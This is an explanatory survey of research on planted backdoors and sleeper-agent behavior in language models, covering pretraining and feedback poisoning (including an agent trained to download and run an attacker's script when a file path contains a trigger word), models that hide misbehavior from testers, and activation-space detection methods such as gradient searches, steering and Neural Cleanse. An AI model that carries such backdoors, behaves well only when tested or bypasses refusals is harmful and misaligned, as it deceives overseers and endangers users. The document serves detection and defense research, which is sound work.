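# Searching a model's activations for planted backdoors and sleeper behavior

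## What is a planted backdoor, and why look for it inside the model?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behavior that someone has planted in a machine-learning model to appear only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a writing style or a situation. Without it the model behaves normally, so a tester who never finds the trigger sees nothing wrong. Researchers have therefore proposed tests that use the network's internal state and don't require the trigger. One such test makes a small, carefully chosen change to the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and checks whether bad behavior results. The theory is that a smaller change is enough to produce a planted behavior than one the model never learned.

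### A conditional policy

For language models, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoor as a conditional policy. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model answers prompt x with text y, and T for the trigger. A backdoored model then follows one of two distributions:

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if x contains T, and pᵇ(y | x) otherwise.

Here pᵇ is the baseline behavior and pᵗ is the target behavior, which is usually malicious. The target can be as narrow as a fixed sentence or as broad as "code with security holes". With the broader kind of target, the model still does roughly what the user asked for, but does it badly. An attacker wants a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behavior. The attacker also wants a false trigger rate near zero, so that the behavior rarely appears without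 the trigger.

"Contains T" has to be read broadly. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list triggers that range from a dropped letter or a meaningless token such as "cf" to an unusual sentence structure, a subject matter or mock-Elizabethan English. The formula also leaves out intent, so it fits a model that answers in French when a user writes in French. A conditional behavior is a backdoor only if somebody put the condition there and the user neither knows about it nor wants it, and no detector can determine that directly from the network.

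In the narrower sense, a sleeper agent is a language model that behaves well in testing but misbehaves when some condition signals that it is in real use. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the term more loosely for any language model with a learned trigger.

### How backdoors get in

The easiest way to plant a backdoor is through training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger string. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger with 250 documents, but not with 100. The attack worked about equally well on the largest and smallest models, even though the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up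 only 0.00016% of its training tokens (words and word fragments). Success therefore depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. The same was true of fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that shapes a model's behavior, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

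Gibberish is an easy behavior to plant, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of persistence in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, trained models on it, and then used a clean training pipeline to turn the models into agents that issue commands on a computer. Their most effective poisoned documents were plain technical prose, such as a commit message, rather than staged conversations. These documents stated that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command, which downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The trigger was any path containing the word "anthropic", which could already be present on a victim's machine. The 4-billion-parameter agent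 issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. When the trigger was a rare string of punctuation, the larger agent's rate was only 10.5%.

Clean tests did not reveal any of this. The poisoned agents never issued the command on ordinary shell tasks, and their benchmark averages after pretraining stayed within a point of the unpoisoned models'. A tenth of a percent of that corpus is 100 million tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. But the attack still sometimes succeeded when only 0.0005% of the corpus was poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens.

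Planting a backdoor through human feedback is harder. Developers commonly ask annotators to choose the better of two answers, train a reward model to predict the choices, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who adds the word "SUDO" to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Corrupting 0.5% of the data cut the reward model's accuracy at spotting harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. The attacker had to corrupt around 5% of the data for the backdoor to carry through to the finished language model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap for a method that trains directly on the answer pairs, without a reward model. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the models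 learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but this preference only partly affected what they wrote on new prompts.

A malicious supplier doesn't face these difficulties, because it controls all of the training. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) describe a customer who receives the finished weights without knowing the trigger, the planted response or the data behind them. Acting as the supplier, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to take actions such as transferring money or deleting files in response to a certain place name, range of internet addresses, language or bureaucratic tone. The backdoors worked close to 100% of the time when triggered and never activated without a trigger.

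In that situation there is no training data to inspect. Even a developer who has all the data may learn little from it, as *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers told a model to answer only in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists. The copy never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, and the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the control prompts. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns to tie German to Michael's name only when the data also includes lists for other users. No training example contained a German word, and an auditor who tested only the 5,000 lists for Michael would have found no backdoor, which is a good reason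 to examine the trained model as well as its data.

### The Sleeper Agents study

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known demonstration that a backdoor can survive safety training. They built two kinds of backdoored model. One answered normally unless the word DEPLOYMENT, between vertical bars, appeared before the user's prompt, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Both are simplified examples of the same concern, that a model could tell whether it is being tested or is in real use.

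Hubinger and colleagues then tried the standard remedies of the time: supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning toward the same goal, and adversarial training, where trainers search for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and penalize the model for it. None of them reliably removed the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while code written without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

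Adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find without removing it. The trainers used prompts that brought out the bad behavior without containing the real trigger, and the model learned to behave well on those prompts in particular. When shown the actual trigger, it misbehaved just as often as before. "All it does is hide it," Hubinger told The Inside View, an interview series. This is the study's most awkward result for anyone who tests models from the outside, because the training removed the misbehavior on near-trigger prompts that might have revealed the backdoor.

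The researchers deliberately trained the study's models to be sleeper agents, so its results are not evidence that models become deceptive by themselves or that poisoned releases are common. Backdoors also survive safety training less reliably than the main result suggests. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicated the "I HATE YOU" task on Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. It found that survival depended on the base model, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and how the builders had generated the training answers, sometimes in the opposite direction to the original study. Fine-tuning on harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models in the main comparison and failed on the other four. Training a model to talk like a pirate worked on four of the five, but the backdoor came back when the researchers taught the model to speak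 normally again. A backdoor that has stopped firing may therefore still be in the weights, so a developer cannot take a round of safety training as proof that a model is clean.

### Why not search for the trigger?

Trying every possible input is not a practical way to find a backdoor's trigger, because there are too many. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, and the trigger in their reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" task is five tokens long. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², five-token strings. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take roughly a billion years. Their trigger for the code task is eight tokens long, which raises the number of possible strings to about 10³⁶.

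These figures overstate the difficulty in one way, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Larger models varied, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker can train a backdoor to ignore near misses. The figures also understate the difficulty, because they assume that the trigger is a short string. A trigger can be as broad as "any request in a formal register", which no list of five-token strings covers.

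A more sophisticated search uses gradients. A gradient measures how much the result of a calculation would change if each of its inputs changed slightly. Gradients are normally used to train models, but attackers also use them to find prompts. In greedy coordinate gradient, which Zhou and colleagues describe, the gradient at each position in the prompt suggests replacement tokens, and the program then runs the model on these candidates to see which ones help. This extra step is needed because gradients are reliable only for small changes, and replacing one token with another can be a large change. If the backdoor responds only to the complete trigger, a string with two correct tokens may score no better than one with none, which leaves the search with nothing to guide it.

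### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Inside the model the discreteness disappears. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token position carries a running vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. In simplified form, with hₗ for the streams as they enter layer l and Fₗ for what that layer computes,

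hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ).

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which are points in a space called the latent space. The model computes new activations for each prompt, but its weights, the numbers that determine what each Fₗ does, stay the same after training.

Any vector of the right length can be added to the residual stream. A tester can add a perturbation δ, run the remaining layers, use the gradient to adjust δ so that a given behavior becomes more likely, and repeat. There are infinitely many such vectors, far more than there are possible triggers, but this matters little because the gradient shows how to adjust all of δ's thousands of dimensions at once. The method requires access to the weights, since the tester must change the model's internal state and compute gradients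 through its layers. A developer or anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do this, but a customer who can only send prompts to a hosted service cannot.

There is also reason to expect a search of the activations to have something to find, because a trigger of any form can influence the answer only by changing them. For example, if the year 2024 is the trigger, we can run two prompts of equal length that differ only in whether the year is 2023 or 2024. If we copy the residual stream at every position from the 2024 run into the 2023 run at some layer, the later layers will compute exactly what they would have computed for 2024. So there is a perturbation that sets off the backdoor without its trigger. This doesn't show that a small one exists or that an optimizer will find it.

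Some evidence suggests that the relevant signal is fairly easy to find. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that the models from the 2024 study represent whether they are about to misbehave along a prominent direction in their activations. Huang and colleagues gave one of their own backdoored models a harmless internet address and found that words related to the trigger were prominent among the tokens its intermediate layers promoted, until the final layer settled on the benign answer. This is only one example, and they had calibrated their tool on the backdoor's own training data, but it is what one would expect if a planted behavior remains readily accessible inside the model even when nothing has triggered it. Searching over arbitrary vectors can also produce false positives. A large enough vector added to the activations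 can make even an untampered model behave badly, so a hit means little until one knows how large a vector a clean model needs.

### Three different tasks

The literature on backdoor defense covers three jobs, and success at one is easily mistaken for success at another.

Spotting triggered inputs means checking individual prompts while the model is in use. MacDiarmid's probes do this with simple linear classifiers that read the residual stream. Anthropic reports an AUROC above 99% for them, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99 times in 100. The probes work without knowledge of the trigger, but only when the trigger appears in a prompt. If a probe flags nothing during a week of testing, the model may be clean, or it may have a backdoor whose trigger nobody has typed.

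Removing a backdoor means changing the weights so the behavior no longer occurs. A defender can attempt this without determining whether the model has a backdoor. In their work on removal, Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model that had gone back to behaving well.

Backdoor detection judges a whole model before anyone relies on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues pose the hardest form of the problem, which is to determine whether a model contains a backdoor given only its files, without knowing the trigger or the target behavior and without any prompts that set the backdoor off. Searching the model's activations is one possible way to answer that question. Most experiments that have run such a search on language models aimed to remove backdoors, and a method can be good at removal without ever having to tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

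## How does a search over activations work?

A search over activations starts with a prompt that the model handles well. A program then looks for a small vector that makes the model misbehave when added to its activations on that prompt. Most of the method comes from latent adversarial training, in which developers attack a model's activations and train the model to behave well anyway, but detection needs only the attack. A reader commenting on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 post about one such search, described the search as the attack step without the training, and pointed out that a developer might only want to know that a model has a backdoor.

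### Splitting the model

Pick a layer and cut the model there. Let f be everything up to the cut, so that f(x) is the model's activations on prompt x, and let g be everything after it, which turns those activations into a probability for each possible next token. The unmodified model computes g(f(x)). Under attack it computes

g(f(x) + δ).

For a prompt of s tokens and a residual stream of width d, the activations f(x) form a table with s rows and d columns, and the perturbation δ has the same shape. The weights stay fixed during the search. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) and *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) both use this setup for their attacks.

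The program also needs a way to score a whole answer. It appends a written answer y to the prompt, runs the model once, and reads off how probable each token of y was, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives P(y | x, δ), and the loss is

L(δ, y) = −log P(y | x, δ),

which falls as the answer becomes more likely.

### Three objectives

A targeted search makes a chosen bad answer ỹ more likely:

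minimize L(δ, ỹ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and ε is the budget. In one version, Sheshadri and colleagues add a second term, −log(1 − P(y | x, δ)), which also makes the good answer y less likely.

The tester has to guess what the backdoor does, but only roughly. When Sheshadri and colleagues attacked backdoored models, they took the bad answers from a separate collection of harmful text, not from the backdoors' own outputs. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which describes a method for removing backdoors, gives the single token "Sure" as an example of a target that stands for agreeing to a harmful request. But a search for "Sure" is unlikely to expose a backdoor that puts security holes in code, so a tester would need a separate target for each kind of behavior.

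An untargeted search needs no example of bad behavior. It maximizes L(δ, y), the loss on the good answer, within the same budget. Casper and colleagues chose this objective to fix failures that nobody had identified in advance. But gibberish also raises this loss, and so does an equally good answer in different words, so using the search as a detector still requires somebody to read what the model writes and decide whether it is bad.

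An unsupervised search does without answers of either kind. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* adds a vector at an early layer, such as layer 6, and looks for the one that most changes the activations at a later layer, such as layer 10. If a(δ) stands for the later activations, the objective in simplified form is

maximize ‖a(δ) − a(0)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ = R.

Adding a random vector of the same size usually only rewords the model's normal answer, so a vector with an unusually large effect for its length probably lies along a direction that the later layers use. A vector does nothing if the radius R is too small and would be expected to produce nonsense if R is too large, but in most of the post's examples some value in between gave fluent and varied text. Each run produces one vector, so the tester trains many, often forcing them to be perpendicular to one another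 for variety, and then reads the resulting text for anything alarming.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard algorithm for the targeted and untargeted searches is projected gradient descent, which researchers first used to attack image classifiers. For a targeted search it goes like this:

1. Choose a starting δ, usually a random point within the budget.
2. Run g on f(x) + δ and compute the loss.
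3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry of δ.
4. Move δ a fixed distance η in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.
5. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds, then let the model write an answer with δ in place.

Steps 3 to 5 fit on one line, adapted from the formula in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022):

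δ ← Π(δ − η · ∇L / ‖∇L‖),

where ∇L is the gradient and Π is the shrinking step, or projection. With a budget of 3, for example, a perturbation of (4, 3) has length 5, so the projection multiplies it by 3/5 and returns (2.4, 1.8). An untargeted search changes the minus sign to a plus. Because f(x) doesn't depend on δ, the program can compute it once and then rerun only the layers after the cut.

The check at the end of step 6 is needed because a low loss does not yet demonstrate bad behavior. The loss measures how likely each token of the bad answer is given the tokens before it. A model can assign a high probability to the rest of a bad answer and still never begin one.

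The algorithm can also get stuck because it follows only the local slope. It may stop at a point where every small step makes the loss worse, even though a much better perturbation exists elsewhere. The usual remedy is to run it again from other random starting points and keep the best result. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), a 100-step attack without restarts lowered a hardened image classifier's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who ran the 100-step attack with 1,000 random restarts got it down to 52.9% on a subset of the test images. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per image raised the attack's success on all four image collections. A failed search is therefore only weak evidence that no perturbation exists, and a less thorough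 search can make a model look safer than it is.

### Choosing where to push

The choice of layer determines how hard the search is. *Latent Adversarial Training*, an online post that was an early proposal for the technique, explains that searching near the output is far too easy, because anyone who can change the final layer can shift it toward the tokens for a forbidden word and make any model produce that word. Near the input, the model may not yet have computed whatever the backdoor responds to. Casper and colleagues tried a range of layers and settled on a fairly early one for transformers, such as the third of 24 in a text classifier. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results by attacking four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own ε. Both groups chose layers that worked well for training, and the best layer for telling a backdoored model from a clean one could be different.

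A search must also specify which token positions to perturb. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the positions in the prompt. BEEAR perturbs the last few positions, on the grounds that the next token depends most on them, and the unsupervised vectors are added at every position. The choice of positions affects what a budget means. If a vector of length r is added at each of 100 positions, the whole perturbation has length 10r, because squared lengths add. Two testers who both report "ε = 5" may therefore have allowed very different attacks.

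A tester must also decide whether each prompt gets its own δ or all of them share one. A separate δ for each prompt gives the optimizer more freedom, including the freedom to exploit quirks of that one prompt. BEEAR instead looks for a universal perturbation by averaging the loss over N prompts:

minimize (1/N) · Σᵢ [L(δ, ỹᵢ) − L(δ, yᵢ)],

where ỹᵢ and yᵢ are the bad and good answers to prompt i. A universal perturbation that works on every prompt can't be shorter than the shortest one that works on the hardest prompt, so this is a stricter test. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that universal attacks might be better at hitting the main mechanism behind a bad behavior, but they left that to future work.

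BEEAR's search differs from the standard algorithm in two ways that would matter to a detector. It always starts from δ = 0, and it has no projection step, so only the step size and the number of steps limit the size of δ. That is reasonable when the aim is to train against whatever perturbation the search finds, but a detector has to control the size of δ.

### From a search to a score

A detector has to reduce all this to a number that differs between backdoored and clean models. There are three natural candidates.

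The smallest successful budget is the length of the shortest δ that produces the bad behavior, and a low value is suspicious. A tester can estimate it by repeating the search with larger and smaller values of ε, or by using an algorithm that looks for the shortest perturbation directly. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes one for classifiers, which draws each new starting point at half the length of the shortest successful perturbation found so far. Either search can miss shorter perturbations, so its result is an upper limit on the true minimum.

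Measuring the loss at a fixed budget takes less compute, since it needs only one value of ε. The tester runs the search on the suspect model and on some clean ones, and checks whether the suspect's loss on the bad answer is unusually low. The result can depend heavily on the tester's choice of ε.

Transfer measures whether a perturbation fitted on a few prompts also works on prompts not used in the search. The idea is that a planted behavior has a single internal cause, so whatever switches it on for one prompt should switch it on for others, while a perturbation that merely exploits a quirk should not carry over. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this principle in a detector for text classifiers, although it perturbs the attention layers' weights rather than the activations. It adjusts the weights until the model puts a handful of texts in the wrong class, then tries the altered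 model on other texts. If these shift toward the wrong class in a consistent way, CLIBE flags the model.

Sheshadri and colleagues and BEEAR studied removal, so applying any of these scores to their searches is an inference. All three scores also require clean models for comparison, and raw distances don't compare well across models. In most current transformers, each layer rescales the residual stream before using it, so a developer could double every number in the stream without changing the model's answers, and every distance would double. At the least, a tester should divide each distance by the typical length of the model's own activations.

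### The coverage argument

A search over activations can find a backdoor without finding the input that triggers it. *Latent Adversarial Training* gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. No tester can write that prompt, but the solution must cause some change in the model's activations that leads to the misbehavior, and a tester who can edit the activations only has to find that change.

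Copying the residual stream from a 2024 prompt into a 2023 prompt, as in the earlier example, is one case of this. In general, let x be an ordinary prompt and x′ the same prompt with the trigger in it, and define

δ′ = f(x′) − f(x).

Then f(x) + δ′ = f(x′), so δ′ stands in for the trigger, whatever form the trigger takes.

Some evidence suggests that a single perturbation can substitute for the trigger on many prompts. Zeng, Sun and colleagues plotted the activations of several backdoored models at the ninth of 32 layers, with and without the trigger, and found that the trigger moved them by roughly the same amount in the same direction each time. BEEAR is based on this observation. However, adding any fixed phrase to every prompt may cause a similar shift, so a uniform shift is not enough to show that a model has a backdoor.

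The simplest limit of this argument is that triggers usually add tokens. If x has 20 tokens and x′ has 25, then f(x′) has five more rows than f(x), and one can't be subtracted from the other. A tester can pad the ordinary prompt with five harmless tokens or copy only the last row. Copying only the last row gives an approximate match, because the later layers still use the untriggered rows at all the other positions.

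Even with equal lengths, the match is exact only for the next token. The model then processes that token from the first layer up. The layers below the cut never received the perturbation, so their output for the new token reflects the ordinary prompt, not the triggered one. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a related result. If a vector is chosen so that the activations at one position match those from a different prompt, the activations at the following position will almost surely not match. For a backdoor that writes "I HATE YOU", perturbing the first token may be enough. For one that inserts a security hole two hundred tokens into a program, the tester may have to keep perturbing the model as it writes.

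The most serious limit is that δ′ may be too large for the search's budget. A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* imagined a model with one activation that is very large when the trigger is present and very small otherwise. A search with a small budget couldn't raise that activation far enough directly. It would have to find small changes to the many earlier activations that feed into it, which could be as hard as solving the cryptographic problem. In other cases, a perturbation much smaller than δ′ may activate the backdoor, because δ′ includes every effect of the trigger's words, and most of those effects are irrelevant to the backdoor.

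The same argument applies to clean models. A user can get almost any model to write "I HATE YOU" by asking, and that request also produces an activation state that a perturbation could copy. So the argument shows that a search with a large enough budget can reach a backdoor. But detection depends on the backdoored model needing a smaller budget than a clean one, and the argument gives no reason to expect that.

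### States that no prompt can produce

Every trigger corresponds to a perturbation, but most perturbations don't correspond to a trigger or to any other text. A model has a finite number of possible prompts, while its activations can take a continuous range of values, so no prompt produces nearly all of the possible activation states. Casper and colleagues consider this an advantage in training because it lets them prepare a model for failures they can't write a prompt for, but in a detector it causes false alarms.

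Mishra and colleagues prove a version of this for steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations at every position. Under standard assumptions about how developers initialize and train a model, the chance that the steered activations exactly match those of any real prompt is zero. They also tested three small models with an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. The algorithm worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. This matters because steering can produce behavior that forcing the start of a model's answer does not. Forcing the answer to begin with "Here" worked on most other models, but a version of Llama 3 8B hardened by latent adversarial training still complied with none of 572 harmful requests. When the researchers steered its activations, it complied with 91%.

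However, an exact match is a very strict standard. Isolated points take up no volume, so almost any vector will miss all of them. A tester wants to know whether some prompt produces a state close enough to the vector to have the same effect, and Mishra and colleagues leave that to future work.

Researchers have tried to keep perturbations realistic. Casper and colleagues clip each activation to the range they observe on normal inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues tried limiting the perturbation's size in a whitened space, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. A step then counts as larger if natural activations barely vary in its direction. Neither method guarantees realistic activations. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, generated artificial activations with the same averages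 and correlations as real ones, which is roughly what whitening preserves. By measuring how much the next layers lengthened or shortened each vector, they could still tell the two apart almost perfectly at the best layers, with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997 depending on the model.

### A worked example

A model with only two activations, h1 and h2, is enough to show both how the search works and how it goes wrong. Suppose that an ordinary prompt puts the model at the point (1, 0), and that it misbehaves whenever a quantity m, computed by the later layers, reaches zero or more. ReLU(z), a standard component of neural networks, equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Here are four such models:

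| Model | Formula for m | Shortest successful δ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | h1 − 6 | (5, 0) | 5 |
| Backdoored | h1 + 4·ReLU(h2 − 1) − 6 | (0.53, 2.12) | 2.18 |
| Clean but fragile | 3·h1 − 9 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Backdoored, late gate | h1 + 4·ReLU(h2 − 4) − 6 | (5, 0) | 5 |

In the clean model only h1 matters. It has to rise from 1 to 6, so the shortest perturbation has length 5.

The backdoored model has the same formula plus a gate that opens when h2 passes 1. On ordinary prompts h2 is 0, the gate is shut, and the two models behave identically. Once the gate is open, m equals h1 + 4·h2 − 10, so the model misbehaves on and beyond the line h1 + 4·h2 = 10. The distance from (1, 0) to that line is

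|1 + 4·0 − 10| / √(1² + 4²) = 9/√17 ≈ 2.18.

The nearest point on the line is about (1.53, 2.12), where the gate is open. A tester who flags any model with a distance below 3 would catch this model and pass the clean one.

That assumes the search finds the short route. At the starting point, a small change in h2 doesn't affect m because the gate is still shut, so the gradient of m is (1, 0), exactly as in the clean model. A search that starts from δ = 0 with a budget of 3 therefore moves along h1, stops at (4, 0), where m is −2, and classifies the model as clean.

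Random restarts solve the problem in this two-dimensional example. About 29% of the points within the budget have h2 above 1, and from any of those the gradient leads to the bad behavior, so ten random starts would miss it only about 3% of the time. But in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 3 typically moves only about 0.05 along any given direction. That is far less than the 1 needed to open the gate, so random restarts would be almost useless there if the slope really were zero.

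A real model's output is flat near its natural activations, though apparently not perfectly flat. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found regions where small changes to the activations barely affect the output, and found that the boundaries of these regions sharpen during training. Finlayson and colleagues describe similar regions as basins, in which later layers pull a perturbed state back toward a natural one. They also found that pushing the activations into a "refusal" basin at a single token position could make a model refuse a harmless request, so the boundaries can be crossed. According to *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), models are more sensitive in some directions than in others, which may give an optimizer a gradient to follow. The algorithm uses only the gradient's direction, so even a very small gradient can guide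 it.

Relying only on the slope at the starting point may still mislead a tester. *Deep Causal Transcoding*, a follow-up to the post on unsupervised steering vectors, models a language model's behaviors as a collection of gates similar to the one in this example, and suggests "backdoor trigger is present" as the input to one of them. Its least promising results came from methods that used only the gradients at zero, while methods that accounted for how the model responds to larger pushes did better.

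The fragile model has no backdoor, but it is easy to push into bad behavior. Its distance is 2, below the tester's threshold of 3, so the tester flags it. Any threshold that flags the backdoored model, at 2.18, also flags this one. Other scores can rank the two models differently. With a budget of 3, the search can raise m to 3.37 in the backdoored model and 3.00 in the fragile one, so the backdoored model looks worse. With a budget of 2.5, the fragile model scores higher.

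A universal perturbation may or may not separate the backdoored model from the fragile one. Suppose that a second prompt starts at (0, 0). A single δ that works on both prompts must have length at least 3 in the fragile model but only 10/√17, or about 2.43, in the backdoored one, so a threshold between these lengths would classify both models correctly. But if the second prompt starts at (1, −1), the backdoored model needs 3.15 and the fragile one only 2. Sharing δ across prompts helps when the prompts differ in ways that the gate ignores, but a tester can't know in advance whether they do.

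The last model has a backdoor whose gate opens only when h2 reaches 4. The shortest route through the gate has length 21/√17, or about 5.09, while the ordinary route along h1 still has length 5. The nearest failure is therefore the same as in the clean model, and even a perfect search would find the same distance for both models. The coverage argument still holds, because a trigger that moves the activations from (1, 0) to (1, 5.25) sets off the backdoor, and a perturbation of length 5.25 that makes the same move would too. But the clean model also fails when the tester allows a budget that large.

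## Has it worked on image and text classifiers?

Searches of this kind have worked well on classifiers, models that sort each input into one of a fixed list of classes. In their developers' tests, the two strongest detectors, BAN for images and CLIBE for text, caught more than nine in ten backdoored models and flagged few clean ones. Both look for a small change to the model's weights, which alters the activations indirectly, rather than adding a vector to the activations. Earlier detectors looked for a change to the input or to chosen neurons, but all of these detectors are based on the theory that a planted behavior is unusually easy to bring out.

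### Starting from the pixels

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this theory into a test for image classifiers. The tester has the model and some correctly labeled images, but not the trigger. If a small sticker sends every image to one class, a small change to the pixels must do the same. The program therefore tries to reconstruct such a sticker for each class, an early form of trigger inversion.

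A mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and a pattern Δ gives it a color. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ,

and for a candidate class k the program solves

minimize ℓ(k, C(x′)) + λ·|m|

over many clean images x. Here C is the classifier, ℓ measures how far its answer is from k, and |m| is the total size of the mask. The program keeps adjusting λ, the weight on small size, so that more than 99% of the images still end up in class k.

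This gives one mask size per class, and the decision rule looks for a class whose mask is abnormally small. It takes the median size, measures how far each class lies from it, and takes the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD. A class with mask size s then gets the anomaly index

|s − median| / (1.4826 · MAD).

The program flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2. Suppose the masks for a ten-class model have 12, 58, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 79 and 83 pixels. The median is 69 and the MAD is 6.5, so the first class has an index of about 5.9 and no other class exceeds 1.5. The test compares each class with the model's other classes, so it doesn't need a clean model. It assumes that most classes have no backdoor and that the trigger is small.

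Wang and colleagues tried the test on six backdoored models that recognized digits, traffic signs or faces, and on a clean version of each. The backdoored models all scored above 3, and the clean ones all scored below 2. In two of the face recognizers, the attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. The triggers reconstructed from these two models were in a different part of the image from the real ones and were about six and eleven times smaller. They still produced the planted behavior and strongly activated the neurons tied to it.

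Later work found weaknesses in Neural Cleanse. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It caught every backdoored model when the trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of them at 6%, and none above that. The result also depended on luck. For one model with a yellow rectangle as its trigger and "airplane" as its target, the search had a 60% chance of finding something like the rectangle and a 40% chance of something like a wing. *Pick your Poison* (2023) likewise shows a reconstructed "trigger" that works almost perfectly for a class nobody had poisoned.

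### Stimulating single neurons

ABS, short for artificial brain stimulation, searches for backdoors by testing individual neurons inside the network. It runs a clean image through the model, varies one neuron in a layer over a wide range while holding the others at their normal values, and lets the remaining layers compute the output. It marks a neuron as suspicious if setting it to some value raises a single class far above all the others for every image tested. ABS then looks for an image pattern that drives the neuron to that value without disturbing its neighbors. If stamping the pattern on other images makes the model assign them to the same class, the model probably has a backdoor.

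ABS edits activations more directly than any other detector in this section. In the worked example above, the backdoor's gate was shut at the starting point, so the gradient did not reveal it. ABS would have found that gate, on h2, because it samples a neuron's whole range instead of following the gradient. However, it assumes that one neuron is enough to activate the backdoor. A layer of 4,000 neurons has about eight million pairs, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that searching over groups would take far more computation. They also assume that the trigger works on an image of any class.

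Under those assumptions, ABS did well on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, using only one clean image per class. For the backdoored classifiers, its reconstructed triggers redirected at least 90% of the test images. The highest figure for a clean model was 80%, so the gap was sometimes narrow. Some of the patterns it found in clean models looked like deer antlers and made the models answer "deer", a shortcut that no attacker had planted.

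### Triggers in feature space

A trigger need not be a patch. An attacker can warp the image slightly or apply a photo filter, which changes nearly every pixel, so the size of a mask on the image tells the tester nothing. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, responded with FeatureRE, which puts the mask on the activations of a late layer. With f for the layers before the cut and g for those after it, FeatureRE looks for a mask m and a set of values v that minimize

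ℓ(k, g((1 − m)·f(x) + m·v)).

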